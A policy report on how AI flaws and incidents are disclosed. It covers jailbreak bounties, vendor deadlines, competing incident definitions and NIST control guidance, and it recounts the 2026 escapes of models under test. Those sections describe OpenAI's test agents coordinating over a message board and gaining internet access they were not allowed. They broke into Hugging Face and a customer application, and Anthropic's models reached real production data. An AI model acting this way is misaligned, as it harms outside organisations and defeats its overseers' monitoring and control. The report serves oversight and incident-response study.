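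Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty partly because a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the other ways to report one inside Google's product. They could mark an answer as unsafe with a button, but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track the complaint. They also found a legal form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had room to explain a method that works on many different requests, which is the information Google would need.

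The most contentious term is whether researchers may publish their findings. Anthropic requires everyone in its paid jailbreak programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its terms as covering even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already resolved, and say that OpenAI's equivalent programme covers all prompts and findings. The case for secrecy is good when a prompt yields weapons instructions, but much weaker when a researcher wants to say, a year after the repair, that the safeguard once failed. Anthropic doesn't require an NDA for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, so it evidently doesn't consider one necessary for every dangerous finding.

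### What a safe harbour covers

Testing someone else's system without permission can break computer crime laws or the vendor's terms of use. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in only 18% of the policies that did not mention AI, and in more than twice that share of the policies that did.

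Anthropic's promise applies only if the researcher avoids other people's data, goes no further than she needs to prove the flaw, and says nothing publicly until Anthropic gives written permission. Anthropic alone decides whether she acted in good faith. The promise does not bind prosecutors or a customer whose files she opened by accident.

The limits are less clear for work on models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes adversarial testing of its models, although the company welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, AI companies' usage rules generally forbid trying to obtain harmful output, so a researcher may have to break them to find anything. It is unclear whether an agent hijack would be excluded. The attack goes through the model, which suggests that it would be, but it gives access to data, which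 the policy exists to prevent. The researcher with the mail agent should ask the vendor in writing before she tests anything beyond her own trial account.

### Deadlines that the finder sets

Security firms often do not let the vendor choose the date of publication. Zenity, which sells security for agents, publishes a flaw 90 days after first reporting it to the vendor or when the fix comes out, whichever is earlier, though it may grant an extension. It will not use any reporting channel that requires a confidentiality agreement. It also reserves the right to publish even if the vendor denies that there is a vulnerability, and will include the vendor's comment if the vendor wants one. This right matters for prompt injection because vendors often describe it as a known limitation.

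Mindgard's policy contains two conflicting deadlines. In its general statement, the company gives vendors 90 days, but in the detailed timeline it commits to publishing 30 days after the first report. A vendor that hears from Mindgard should ask which deadline applies. The company may extend the period by up to 30 days at a time if the vendor can show progress, and may warn users sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

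These deadlines conflict with some vendors' rules. A Zenity researcher who published on day 90 without Anthropic's written confirmation would lose the protection of Anthropic's safe harbour, however dangerous the flaw was to users. But if researchers always wait for permission, the vendor can take as long as it likes. Guan waited about six months to publish the flaw in Anthropic's coding tool, twice as long as Zenity would have. Zenity and Mindgard both gain customers from the publicity, so they have a commercial interest in when flaws are published. Still, without a deadline, a vendor loses nothing by leaving a report unanswered while customers keep using the agent.

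### Flaws that several models share

If hidden text that deceives one company's mail agent also works on models from three rivals, all four companies need to know. Anthropic asks researchers to report such a flaw to each company separately. The companies request different information on their report forms and have different confidentiality rules.

Vendors may not fix a flaw even when researchers report it to all of them. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which security researchers told the makers of several commercial language systems that a single imperceptible change to a text's encoding could mislead their models. The researchers heard little back, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

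Confidentiality agreements can make reporting a flaw to a second developer risky as well as tedious. Anthropic promises in its general policy never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws elsewhere, but participants in its jailbreak programme may not disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that participants cannot be sure whether they are allowed to warn a second developer. The developers could warn each other instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has brokered an agreement to share such information, but how much they share under it is not public.

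A group of university researchers released FLARE-AI in July 2026 so that one report could reach everyone who needs to see it. In a 2025 proposal, Longpre and others had called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports along the chain of affected companies. FLARE-AI provides the form and the routing, but legal protection still depends on vendors and legislators.

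The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. A reporter has to fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The form of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53.

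When a researcher names the affected model, FLARE-AI suggests recipients for the report, including the model's developer, relevant security agencies and incident databases. She can add others from a list of dozens, and FLARE-AI sends the report through their programming interfaces or official email addresses. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can feed it into their own systems without retyping it. She can also download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its servers by default.

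Longpre and colleagues tested early prototypes of the FLARE-AI form by having security researchers report real flaws they had previously found. The participants ran into ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team then fixed. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads developers to receive more reports or repair flaws faster, and Longpre and colleagues list both questions as future work.

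FLARE-AI's creators also raise several objections to it. A service that distributes details of unrepaired flaws could attract attackers, although they would find little on FLARE-AI's servers. Someone could misuse the routing to send false reports in bulk. Large developers will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems. A short form may leave out details that a particular vendor needs, in which case the researcher would again have to answer emails.

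Sending the report to everyone at once also increases the risk that details will leak, and a researcher who wants to protect all users has to wait for the slowest developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse to manage this. It would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, notify all affected developers and relevant governments under one time limit, and pay the finder from a fund the developers supply. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled software flaws in a similar way since 1988, and FLARE-AI can already pass reports to it. Neither CERT/CC nor FLARE-AI can compel a developer to respond.

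### AI developers as finders: OpenAI's reports to JFrog

AI companies now send flaw reports as well as receive them. In July 2026, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which stores and delivers the packages developers use to build software. OpenAI's models had found one of the flaws during a test and used it to reach the internet, as a step in the intrusion at Hugging Face. The models found others during the review that followed.

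OpenAI and JFrog followed the usual order of disclosure. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had reported the flaw to the vendor, but did not name the vendor or the product. It named Artifactory on July 28. By then JFrog had announced a fix, protected customers on its own cloud service, and told those who run Artifactory themselves to upgrade. ToolsLib (2026), citing a count by the news site BleepingComputer, reports that eight CVE records for the patched release credit OpenAI. According to the release notes, an attacker who combined several of the flaws could do critical damage where a customer had allowed anonymous access, which is off by default.

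OpenAI was in an unusual position for the finder of a flaw. Under the ordinary rules of good-faith research, a tester proves a flaw with as little intrusion as possible and then stops. Here the models had already exploited the flaw when OpenAI reported it, so the report was partly the clean-up after an incident. OpenAI was also a customer and could install the repair at once. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the time from the first security event to a fully patched system at OpenAI at less than two days. JFrog presents that speed as the new industry standard, as a vendor might be expected to do after a quick repair. Other customers who host the product themselves did not have such close contact with its makers, and their safety depended on how soon they read the notice.

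### What volume does to deadlines

By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities found by Claude models to 680 open-source projects, an average of more than seven each. The projects had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent and some of the bugs were minor, so the low rate doesn't show that maintainers are careless. Volunteers run many open-source projects, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting because they need time to write patches.

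Anthropic also has a backlog. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Bugs are now easy to find, but there are too few people who can tell whether a bug is real and what to do about it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings, and warns that these may include false alarms.

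Maintainers with more reports than they can read need longer deadlines. The argument for shorter deadlines is that if one company's model can find a flaw, another's probably can too, and an attacker may be using it. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, expects other researchers with AI tools to independently find many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog, and worries that attackers will exploit some before Anthropic gets to them. Attackers can also act quickly after a flaw is published. *Policy Pulse* describes a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that attackers began exploiting within 20 hours of the advisory.

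Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws found in other organizations' software. For reports made on or after January 1, 2027, it shortens the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

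OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timeline. A security engineer reviews each finding before OpenAI reports it, and publication usually waits for the vendor's consent. OpenAI reserves the right to publish without consent if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor neglects it. Having no deadline is easier on overworked maintainers, but it leaves users with no date by which they can expect to hear of a danger. OpenAI also tries to get more flaws fixed through *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme it runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. Engineers check the models' findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches.

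Anthropic gives other companies 30 days to repair a serious flaw. Its rules for people who report flaws in the other direction, to Anthropic, seem inconsistent with this, because they set no deadline for repairs and ask researchers not to disclose a flaw until Anthropic agrees to publication. One reason may be that Anthropic can repair its own servers without waiting for users to install anything. A researcher could still fairly ask it to accept the same 30-day deadline, which it considers sufficient for a volunteer.

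Confidentiality can also stop a warning from reaching others whose systems have the same flaw. Anthropic at first restricted what organisations with early access to its Mythos model could share about threats they found with it. In May 2026 it changed the rule to let them warn others who might be exposed, as Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports.

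Shorter deadlines also shorten the wait less than they seem to, because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic sends the report. Anthropic avoids sending a project large numbers of reports without first trying to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain, so a flaw could spend months in the queue before Anthropic tells them about it. To keep some public record of these findings, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each one it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. However, the date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the fingerprint first appeared, so outsiders cannot fully verify how long a flaw has waited.

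## What counts as an incident and what a report should contain

Someone who finds a flaw can usually reproduce it, but an incident may happen only once, to people who know little about the software involved. Before anyone reports an incident, someone has to decide that the event qualifies, and official definitions differ on whether even common agent failures count.

### Competing definitions

The usual US definition of an incident comes from computer security. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, quotes it from federal law. An incident is an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system that holds it. A violation of law, security policy or acceptable use rules, or an imminent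 threat of one, also counts. An event can qualify without harming anyone. However, the phrase "without lawful authority" fits an intruder better than an agent that has its own login.

On May 14, 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents and put forward two working definitions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes "AI cybersecurity incidents" as attacks on an AI system that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system, or of related systems and the information stored on them. Examples include prompt injection, model theft and poisoned training data. In "AI-induced incidents", the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Examples range from a criminal getting a model's help with a bioweapon to a model hallucinating.

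The definition of an AI cybersecurity incident omits the older clause on policy violations, so it no longer counts when an agent breaks company rules without endangering any system. An AI-induced incident requires actual harm. Raunak and Cihon add that the definition could be limited further, for example to harms to national security and public safety, which would exclude nearly all incidents involving an engineering firm's mail.

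The OECD also counts an event as an incident only if it harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Unlike NIST's harm-based category, the OECD's definition is paired with a second term, "hazard", which companies can use to record near misses.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA added the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The limits may be implicit, and the action need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable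 or imminent risk of one.

The mail agent that forwarded a medical file after a prompt injection did not cause a control incident. The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, and the agencies treat actions that follow a prompt injection as instructed. The leak would be an AI cybersecurity incident under NIST's May definition.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, arguing that the model does not endanger national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would be an incident, so a worrying laboratory result could count even if nothing had gone wrong outside the lab. This definition is weak because developers write the claims themselves. A developer that claims little would have few incidents, unless a government agency insisted on stronger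 claims.

*All Governances Papers*, from Apollo Research, the AI safety group behind the proposal, compares choosing a definition to a company's handling of cyberattacks. A narrow definition misses attacks, a wide one wastes the security team's time, and a complicated one delays the response while staff work out whether the event qualifies. The definition of a control incident could be criticized as too complicated, because staff must check everything the agent read for hidden instructions before they can know whether an action was uninstructed.

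### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five events. Several answers are judgements, because the agencies wrote their definitions in general terms.

| Event | Usual security definition | NIST: AI cybersecurity | NIST: AI-induced | OECD | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocks a message that a prompt injection told the agent to send | If the threat was imminent | If the threat was imminent | No | Hazard | No |
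| An agent with valid permissions deletes its user's files unasked | Arguable | No | Yes, unless limited to public dangers | Probably | Yes, if significant |
| A model under test enters an outside company's server on its own initiative, and the company never notices | Yes | Doubtful | If harm followed | If harm followed; otherwise a hazard | Yes |
| A model breaks the limits of a test, but the damage stays inside it | If it broke a security policy | No | No | Hazard, if it could plausibly happen outside | Yes, if significant |
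| People gain access to a restricted model | Yes | Probably | If harm followed | Hazard, or an incident if harm followed | No |

Whether the blocked message counts as an incident depends on how close the agent came to sending it. The file was never in danger if the mail server rejects all outside addresses, but the threat was imminent if an employee happened to see the message and cancelled it. A company that receives hostile emails all day could defend reporting thousands of incidents or none from the same log.

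Suppose the office manager asks the agent to free some disk space and it deletes the firm's archived drawings. A security team would find no intruder, since the agent used the permissions it had. This is a control incident if the request did not cover deleting the drawings. If the manager had mistaken the archive for a copy and asked the agent to delete it, the agent would have done as it was told. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for agents, points out that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user. The drawings are lost in both cases, but the fixes differ. The vendor might respond to a mistaken instruction by adding a warning before large deletions, whereas an agent that exceeded its instructions may need tighter permissions or a different model.

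None of the definitions requires the victim to notice an intrusion, so unnoticed intrusions are also incidents, but they appear in nobody's figures. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at frontier AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer of 2026. These numbers are better read as an admission of poor monitoring than as an estimate. A detected intrusion is a control incident for the developer and an ordinary cybersecurity incident for the company whose server the model entered, so a tally that collects reports from both will count it twice unless someone matches them.

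Harm inside a test is harder to classify because developers run tests to provoke failures. Nothing has gone wrong if a model attacks a dummy server because testers told it to, but if it switches off the monitor to finish sooner, it has broken a limit that would also matter in a product. The control definition rightly includes this second case, but as a result, a laboratory that tests often and looks closely will record more incidents than one that does neither. Only the word "significant" excludes trivial cases, and companies will interpret it differently.

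The last event has a precedent in April 2026, when the press reported that people had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Because people carried out the reported breach, it was not a control incident, however dangerous the model. It fits the usual security definition and probably NIST's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, although prompting a model without copying it or damaging anything is a less obvious case than stealing it. Under the harm-based definitions, the answer depends on what the people did with their access, which the developer might not be able to find out. The OECD's "hazard" avoids that difficulty, because a developer restricts a model when it believes that others could plausibly do harm with it.

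No definition clearly covers all five events. A company would do better to record the facts that determine the classification (who or what started the action, whether it crossed a limit, whether anything stopped it, and who was harmed) and then apply each authority's definition.

### Why surveys and databases disagree

A Cloud Security Alliance survey with 418 respondents found that 65% of organisations had had a security incident involving an agent. *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* (Kelly, 2026) reports on a poll of cybersecurity leaders by the software company ServiceNow. In that poll, 88% of the UK firms had experienced an "agent-related security incident" in the past year, and only 36% of those polled said they could contain one in under 24 hours.

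If the 418 respondents were a random sample, chance alone would rarely move the 65% by more than five points in either direction. How respondents define "incident" could move it much further. Suppose, for simplicity, that incidents occur at random and at the same average rate, λ a year, at every firm. The share of firms with at least one incident in a year is then 1 − e^(−λ), so 65% implies about 1.05 incidents per firm and 88% implies about 2.1. If respondents to one survey counted twice as many events as respondents to the other, that would be enough to produce the whole gap.

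If a stricter definition counted only incidents that caused real harm, and one incident in ten did, the same arithmetic would put the share of firms with an incident at about 10% using the lower figure and 19% using the higher one. These numbers are only an illustration, because real firms differ in size and in how many agents they run. But depending on the definition, a report on the same year could say that 88% of firms had an incident or that about one in five was harmed.

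ServiceNow sells software for managing and controlling agents, and its security chief, Ben de Bont, presented the year's publicised incidents as a warning about using AI without the right controls. The Cloud Security Alliance has a similar but weaker interest because it runs an assurance scheme for AI vendors. These interests don't show that the figures are wrong, and some errors make the figures too low, because a security chief can't report an agent's leak that looked like an employee's misdirected email.

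Public databases hold far fewer cases, and different ones. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so it covers biased hiring software as well as hijacked agents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a 2021 analysis by In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, of 169 incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021. In 95% of them there was no attacker, so a database limited to attacks on AI would have kept about eight. The collection predates today's agents, and attacks are probably a larger share now, but the total would still depend mostly on how an incident is defined.

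The Cloud Security Alliance's 65% corresponds to about 270 respondents whose organisations each had at least one incident, while OWASP's incomplete round-up for early 2026 listed eight incidents. Some of the difference is due to secrecy, because a company will report things in a survey that it would never announce publicly. Some must also be due to a broader definition of an incident, since respondents may have counted blocked attempts and small mistakes that no database would list. Nobody can say how much each contributes without descriptions of the events behind the survey answers.

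Neither kind of source can show whether agents are becoming safer. The share of firms with an incident will rise as firms deploy more agents, even if each agent fails less often. Measuring safety over time would require a fixed definition of an incident and a rate of incidents per agent task. The vendors who host the agents have the task counts.

### What an investigator needs

To explain why an agent acted as it did, Ezell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cause: those in the system, those in its context, and those they call cognitive, such as the agent misunderstanding its user's request. A leaked file could result from any of the three. To determine which, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools.

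Applied to the mail agent, a good report would contain roughly the following.

| Record | What it helps to establish | In the leak of the medical file |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and the surrounding software | Whether other customers are exposed; what to rerun | The versions in use that morning |
| The vendor's standing instructions and the user's request | Whether the agent did what it was asked | The manager asked only for a summary |
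| Everything the agent read | Whether someone planted an instruction | The line in white text |
| Tool calls in order, with their inputs and results | What the agent did, and when it went wrong | A search for a medical assessment, then a send |
| Identity and permissions | Whose authority the agent used | The office manager's access rights |
| Settings and recent changes to them | Whether someone had removed a safeguard | Approval for outgoing mail switched off |
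| The model's reasoning, where the vendor keeps it | How the agent interpreted its task | Whether it took the hidden line for the manager's order |
| Effects and people affected | Who needs a warning | The employee on sick leave |

A report should describe the tool calls in the most detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists four ways tool use can go wrong: the tool malfunctions, or the agent picks the wrong tool, gives it the wrong inputs, or uses several tools in the wrong order. If the vendor writes only that "the agent sent a file in error", readers can't tell which of these happened or who should fix it. The paper also recommends tracking the authentication tokens each tool used, so that investigators can trace an action to an identity and its permissions. The report should identify the token without reproducing it, because someone who stole the report could otherwise use the token.

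A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but weaker than its tool calls. It may omit what influenced the model, and some vendors keep only a summary. If the reasoning mentions summarising mail but the tool log shows a search of the personnel folder, the investigator should rely on the tool log.

Investigators can answer some questions only by running the agent again, for example with the hidden line removed. Ezell and colleagues therefore describe what developers would have to supply for investigators to reconstruct an incident. Investigators need many runs with the original model, settings and tools, which is impossible if the vendor has withdrawn the model or the hostile web page has changed. When one agent hands work to others, investigators also have to combine several logs, as *Visibility into AI Agents* recommends for understanding how agents affect one another.

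Much of this material is sensitive. For example, the log of the medical leak contains the medical file itself. Ezell and colleagues would have developers and deployers include some of the evidence in the report by default and keep the rest for investigators who request it, which works only if someone has the authority to make that request.

It also works only if the records exist. Saul, who manages the team at Amazon's cloud business that helps customers through security incidents, found in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026) that the fastest responders had prepared differently rather than bought more tools. They had already worked out how to govern the identities of software accounts and set up their monitoring. For the engineering firm, that would mean giving the agent a separate account and arranging to store a copy of its tool calls before the first hostile email arrived.

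The amount of detail also depends on the reader. NIST's slides from the same workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority, and information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The authority may need the name of the engineering firm, but other developers need the wording of the attack and the route the file took, which the vendor can share without naming anyone.

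### The October 2026 practices

NIST, NSA and CISA issued their guidance after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may use it too. Its ten practices follow the stages of ordinary incident management.

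| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of staff and organisation |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. notifying government; 10. sharing information publicly |

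Much of the technical advice is familiar, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires. But the agencies also tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. A test environment should therefore reach the network only through a monitored gateway, limited where possible to a short list of approved addresses. Developers should be able to cut an agent off quickly, and they should look for places where an agent could store copies of a model or run one unobserved.

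According to Johnson, the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies do almost exactly that, because their tests generate more data than people can read. It is unrealistic for people to review everything, so the advice makes most sense as a call for fixed technical limits to back up the AI monitor. The agencies also want senior executives to know the risks and take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

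The guidance lists affected parties, government and the public as separate recipients of reports. This is its most useful feature on reporting, because a notice to one may never reach the others. Under the guidance, developers should also open a channel for outsiders to report control incidents, because the victim may be the first to see one.

These practices are voluntary, and each developer assesses its own incidents. The agencies tell each organisation to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, and say that some practices may apply only above a certain severity. They leave further work on the scores for later. Two laboratories could therefore judge the same escape differently, with one publishing an account and the other recording it as minor. The definition used for the practices also excludes prompt injection, so most agent failures that researchers have documented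 in commercial products would have to go through ordinary security reporting.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is too strong as a description of the whole document, which includes a practice on affected parties and a channel for outside reports. But both are tasks for the developer, and the guidance is addressed to organisations that run agents. A company that finds an unknown agent in its systems needs instead to know how to recognise it, which records to save and whom to contact.

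NIST's plans so far do little to meet the objection. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice of NIST's report on the May meeting, lists future work on evidence collection, information sharing and incident response guidelines. NIST also promises to clarify the responsibilities of "model developers, deployers, and users". A company that an agent has broken into may be none of these. It can use a developer's reporting channel only if it knows which developer's model was involved, and its own logs may show only an unfamiliar network address.

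## The 2026 intrusions by models under test and how they were disclosed

In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. In July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and they turned out to be ones OpenAI had been testing. Some of the year's intrusions went unnoticed for months, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later revised their first public accounts.

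### Hugging Face and OpenAI in July

The intrusion lasted from Saturday, July 11, to July 13. Hugging Face detected it, shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company wrote that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that it did not know which model was involved. It suggested that someone had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open model that had none, and did not mention a developer's own test. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that his company had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

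Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from its own data, using more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim analysing attack commands from an attacker writing them. The company then ran an open model on its own machines. OpenAI had the agents' instructions and transcripts, which would have answered many of Hugging Face's questions, but had not yet connected them to the attack.

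OpenAI took four days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face to its own models, according to the technical report it published on August 26. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On July 19, a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but showed no sign of a link to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI system during its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

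Counted from the July 19 alert, OpenAI disclosed the intrusion quickly. It told Hugging Face in a day and the public in two, long before it had finished investigating. Delangue thanked OpenAI's team and saw no malicious intent. But on July 25, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI had realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's public notice, by which time Hugging Face had called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman alleged "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when asked what they were. A month later, OpenAI's own report confirmed the main point. According to Fortune's summary (2026), the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

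### When OpenAI discovered the problem

The technical report also describes signs of trouble before the intrusion. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for one another, and on May 26 some of them gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed both around that time. Also on May 26, agents in unrelated research used Hugging Face users' accounts. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that episode to the July intrusion.

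On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, a test of how well a model can attack computer systems, and saw that the agents were exchanging messages. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and it continued. Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The next day, responders found that the service had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and on July 6 OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog, the service's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by July 8.

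| Signal | What some of OpenAI's staff knew | Time from the Hugging Face intrusion | Time until OpenAI told Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages, and agents had internet access against the rules | About 6 weeks before | About 8 weeks |
| June 27 | A test run was behind suspicious network activity | 14 days before | 23 days |
| July 5 | An internal service used by agents was compromised | 6 days before | 15 days |
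| July 19 | Unusual activity had appeared in research systems again | 8 days after it began | 1 day |

The Hugging Face intrusion took place in July, so nobody could have told the company about it in June. When OpenAI discovered the incident depends on what counts as discovery. It learned on July 20 that a particular organisation had been attacked, but it knew by June 27 that models under test had broken out of their limits, and one team had learned this in late May. The earlier discovery matters more, because a company that knows its limits have failed has reason to stop the run and look for effects outside the test. If OpenAI had done both in June, it might have prevented the intrusion.

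In its defence, OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. The company adds that agents can behave in new ways that fit neither its safety nor its security categories. This is a believable explanation for an oversight at a large company, but it also means that the July 5 repair addressed the broken service and not the agents that had broken it.

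In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have", thereby admitting a failure rather than only a missed opportunity.

Delangue told Fortune (2026) in early August that he did not understand why frontier laboratories don't analyse their agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring", and he asked OpenAI to release redacted records of what the agents did. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In saying so, OpenAI largely concedes Delangue's point, since it means the evidence was readable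 at the time.

### What OpenAI added to its first account

OpenAI called its July 21 findings preliminary and updated the post on July 28 and 29. It gave further details at the Black Hat security conference on August 5 and in the August 26 report. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, published a separate analysis, also on August 26, covering a period that OpenAI had set.

| Subject | July 21 | Later |
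|---|---|---|
| The more capable of the two models | A "pre-release model" | July 28: an internal research prototype never meant for release |
| Others affected | Hugging Face only | July 28: also four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other evaluations |
| Coordination | Not mentioned | August 5: the agents had used a shared message board |
| Detection | OpenAI's security team found the activity internally | August 26: an alert on July 19, a link on July 20, and earlier signals from late May |
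| OpenAI's own systems | Models moved through its research testing environment | August 26: agents gained administrator control of a research cluster on July 19 |

Some of the information in the second row came from outside OpenAI. On July 28, the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that OpenAI's agents had also hacked something belonging to one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) traced it to the project behind the benchmark that the agents were trying to solve. OpenAI's July 28 update named neither Modal nor the customer. It described the four cases as use of accounts and said that one account had served as a relay. In August, OpenAI reported that an agent had taken full control of the customer's application and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging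 Face. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised.

Most of these additions are a normal result of publishing early, and an incomplete warning on July 21 was more useful to other companies than a complete one in late August would have been. The statement on detection is harder to excuse. It was literally true, because the July 19 alert came from OpenAI's own monitoring, but OpenAI had opened a security incident over the same agents' test environment two weeks earlier, and readers of the July 21 post would not have guessed that.

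### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review and stopped all cyber evaluations on July 23, and by the next day it had found three incidents involving six runs. The earliest incident dated from April. In the most serious one, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's production data.

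All three incidents took place in or through a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. On Monday, July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on July 30.

Anthropic argued that its case differed from OpenAI's because it had looked for incidents without waiting for a complaint, and because its models had found an open path to the internet rather than forcing one. It had also told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the setup was more to blame than the models' conduct.

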